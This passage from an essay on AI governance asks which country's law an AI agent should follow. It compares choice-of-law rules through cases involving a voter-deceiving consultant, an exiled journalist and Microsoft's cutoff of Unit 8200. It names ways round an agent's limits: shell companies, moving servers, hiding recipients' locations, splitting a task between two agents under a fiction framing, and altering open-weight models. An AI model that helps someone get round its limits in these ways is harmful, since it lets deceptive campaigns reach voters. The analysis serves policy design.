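| Law the agent follows | Response to the order | What the consultant can do next | Can the consultant still choose the law? |
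|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's | Refuses | Register a company in the third country and have it give the order | Yes, unless the agent looks through the company to its owner |
| The server's | Complies | Nothing more is needed | Yes |
| The developer's | Depends on the developer | Buy an agent from a developer in the third country | Yes, if a suitable developer exists there |
| The place of effect's | Refuses | Nothing lawful, because the voters stay where they are | No |
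| The strictest of all these | Refuses | Nothing lawful | No |

The server rule is the easiest to exploit, since changing servers costs little. It could also give erratic results. If a cloud company moved the work to another country overnight, the agent might accept an order in the morning that it had refused the evening before.

A rule based on the controller's law would be harder to evade if the agent applied something like Anthropic's ownership test. The consultant would then have to move abroad or find a willing partner there. But this rule would not protect the voters against a second consultant who had always lived in the third country. The agent would carry out that person's order, although the harm to the voters would be the same.

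If the agent follows the law of the place where its actions have their effect, neither consultant gains anything by moving. But the agent has to know where the voters are. Kolt and colleagues suggest that it could use location data, information about the user and the terms of legal agreements. A consultant can manipulate most of these. A consultant could also give the agent a list of email addresses without countries, or have one agent write the messages as supposed fiction and another send them. Deceiving the agent like this would be evasion rather than arbitrage. Letting the contract name the governing law would be worse, because the consultant would name the third country's.

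The rule that protects voters from the consultant can do serious harm when the law at the place of effect is repressive. Suppose an exiled journalist in Berlin asks an agent to edit an article about corruption for readers at home, where criticising the president is a crime. The agent would help if it followed the controller's law or the law of a German server. But it would refuse if it followed the law of the place of effect, which would let a dictator censor journalism in Germany.

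If an agent follows the strictest law that applies, any country with a connection to an order could block it. An article on the open internet, for example, might have readers in every country. Sometimes no law is the strictest. When one country requires a company to stop trading with Cuba and another has a blocking statute that forbids the company to comply, an agent cannot satisfy both by being cautious.

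A narrower rule might avoid the worst results by having an agent refuse only what nearly every country treats as a serious crime, such as extortion or murder, wherever the controller, server and victim are. This fits the priority that O'Keefe and colleagues give to core criminal law. Moving abroad would not help the controller get around the rule, and the journalist could still publish. But the rule would not cover most of the cases in which arbitrage is attractive. It might allow the consultant's messages, for example, because countries differ on how far to restrict political campaigning.

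Even an agent that follows only one law has to work out what that law means. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could estimate how a court would rule. American federal courts do something similar when they apply a state's law and have to guess how that state's highest court would decide. An agent with a cross-border order would first have to settle which jurisdiction's court to consider, which a federal judge already knows.

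Governments might also choose different rules. If the neighbour required agents to follow the law of the place of effect and the third country required them to follow the law of the server's location, the consultant would buy an agent in the third country. However well the neighbour designed its rule, the consultant could still choose a jurisdiction by choosing a supplier. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can also alter it and run it without its provider's limits.

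### Who should set the limits?

Some critics object that companies have no authority to make these decisions. Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country", but he was arguing that a company may decide what it sells and to whom. A defender of Unit 8200 could argue that it gathers intelligence to prevent attacks like the one Hamas carried out on 7 October 2023. On this view, Israeli ministers and courts should decide how much surveillance that justifies because, unlike Microsoft's executives, they answer to the public.

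Berger asks whether Microsoft objected to the use of its cloud or to the surveillance programme itself. If it objected to the programme, it might also have to worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel and Windows. He warns that a company that carelessly cuts off a security agency could damage a lawful and justified programme, and that agencies may respond by avoiding foreign suppliers. He suggests that American lawmakers could consider giving their government a say in such decisions. But he also thinks an outside check is necessary, because courts and officials tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime.

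The argument for elected governments is strongest when the people affected can vote in their elections. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not elect the Israeli government, and the voters the consultant wants to deceive do not elect the consultant's government. Giving the US government a say would add a third electorate, which might or might not care about the people affected. The objection to company power is sound, but it does not show that the controller's government has a better claim to decide for foreigners.

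O'Keefe and colleagues offer their proposal partly as an answer to this objection. They argue that AI developers are a tiny and unrepresentative group, so an agent should take its limits from the law instead of its developer's values. "In a republic", they write, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. This is a good reason for an agent working in a democracy to follow that democracy's law, but a much weaker reason for an agent to follow a dictatorship's law or to apply one democracy's law to people in another.

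Laws can be unjust in democracies too. A human official who receives a lawful but cruel order can delay it, leak it or warn the victim, while an agent that rigorously follows the law would do none of these. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and they leave open how strictly agents should obey. Kolt and colleagues describe obeying the law as a minimum, to which developers can add ethical limits. But those limits would reflect the developers' own values, which again raises the question of who gave them the authority.

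The effect of a provider's refusal depends on how easily the customer can go elsewhere. When Microsoft withdrew its services, Unit 8200 reportedly had another supplier in mind, so the withdrawal looked much like an ordinary refusal to sell. If every large cloud company had the same limits, a refusal would be far more effective and much closer to making law. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger in the courts, where a single American trial judge could change the behaviour of every agent if all agents followed the latest ruling. They suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. A controller in Nairobi whose agent followed American law would have no say in choosing those judges either.
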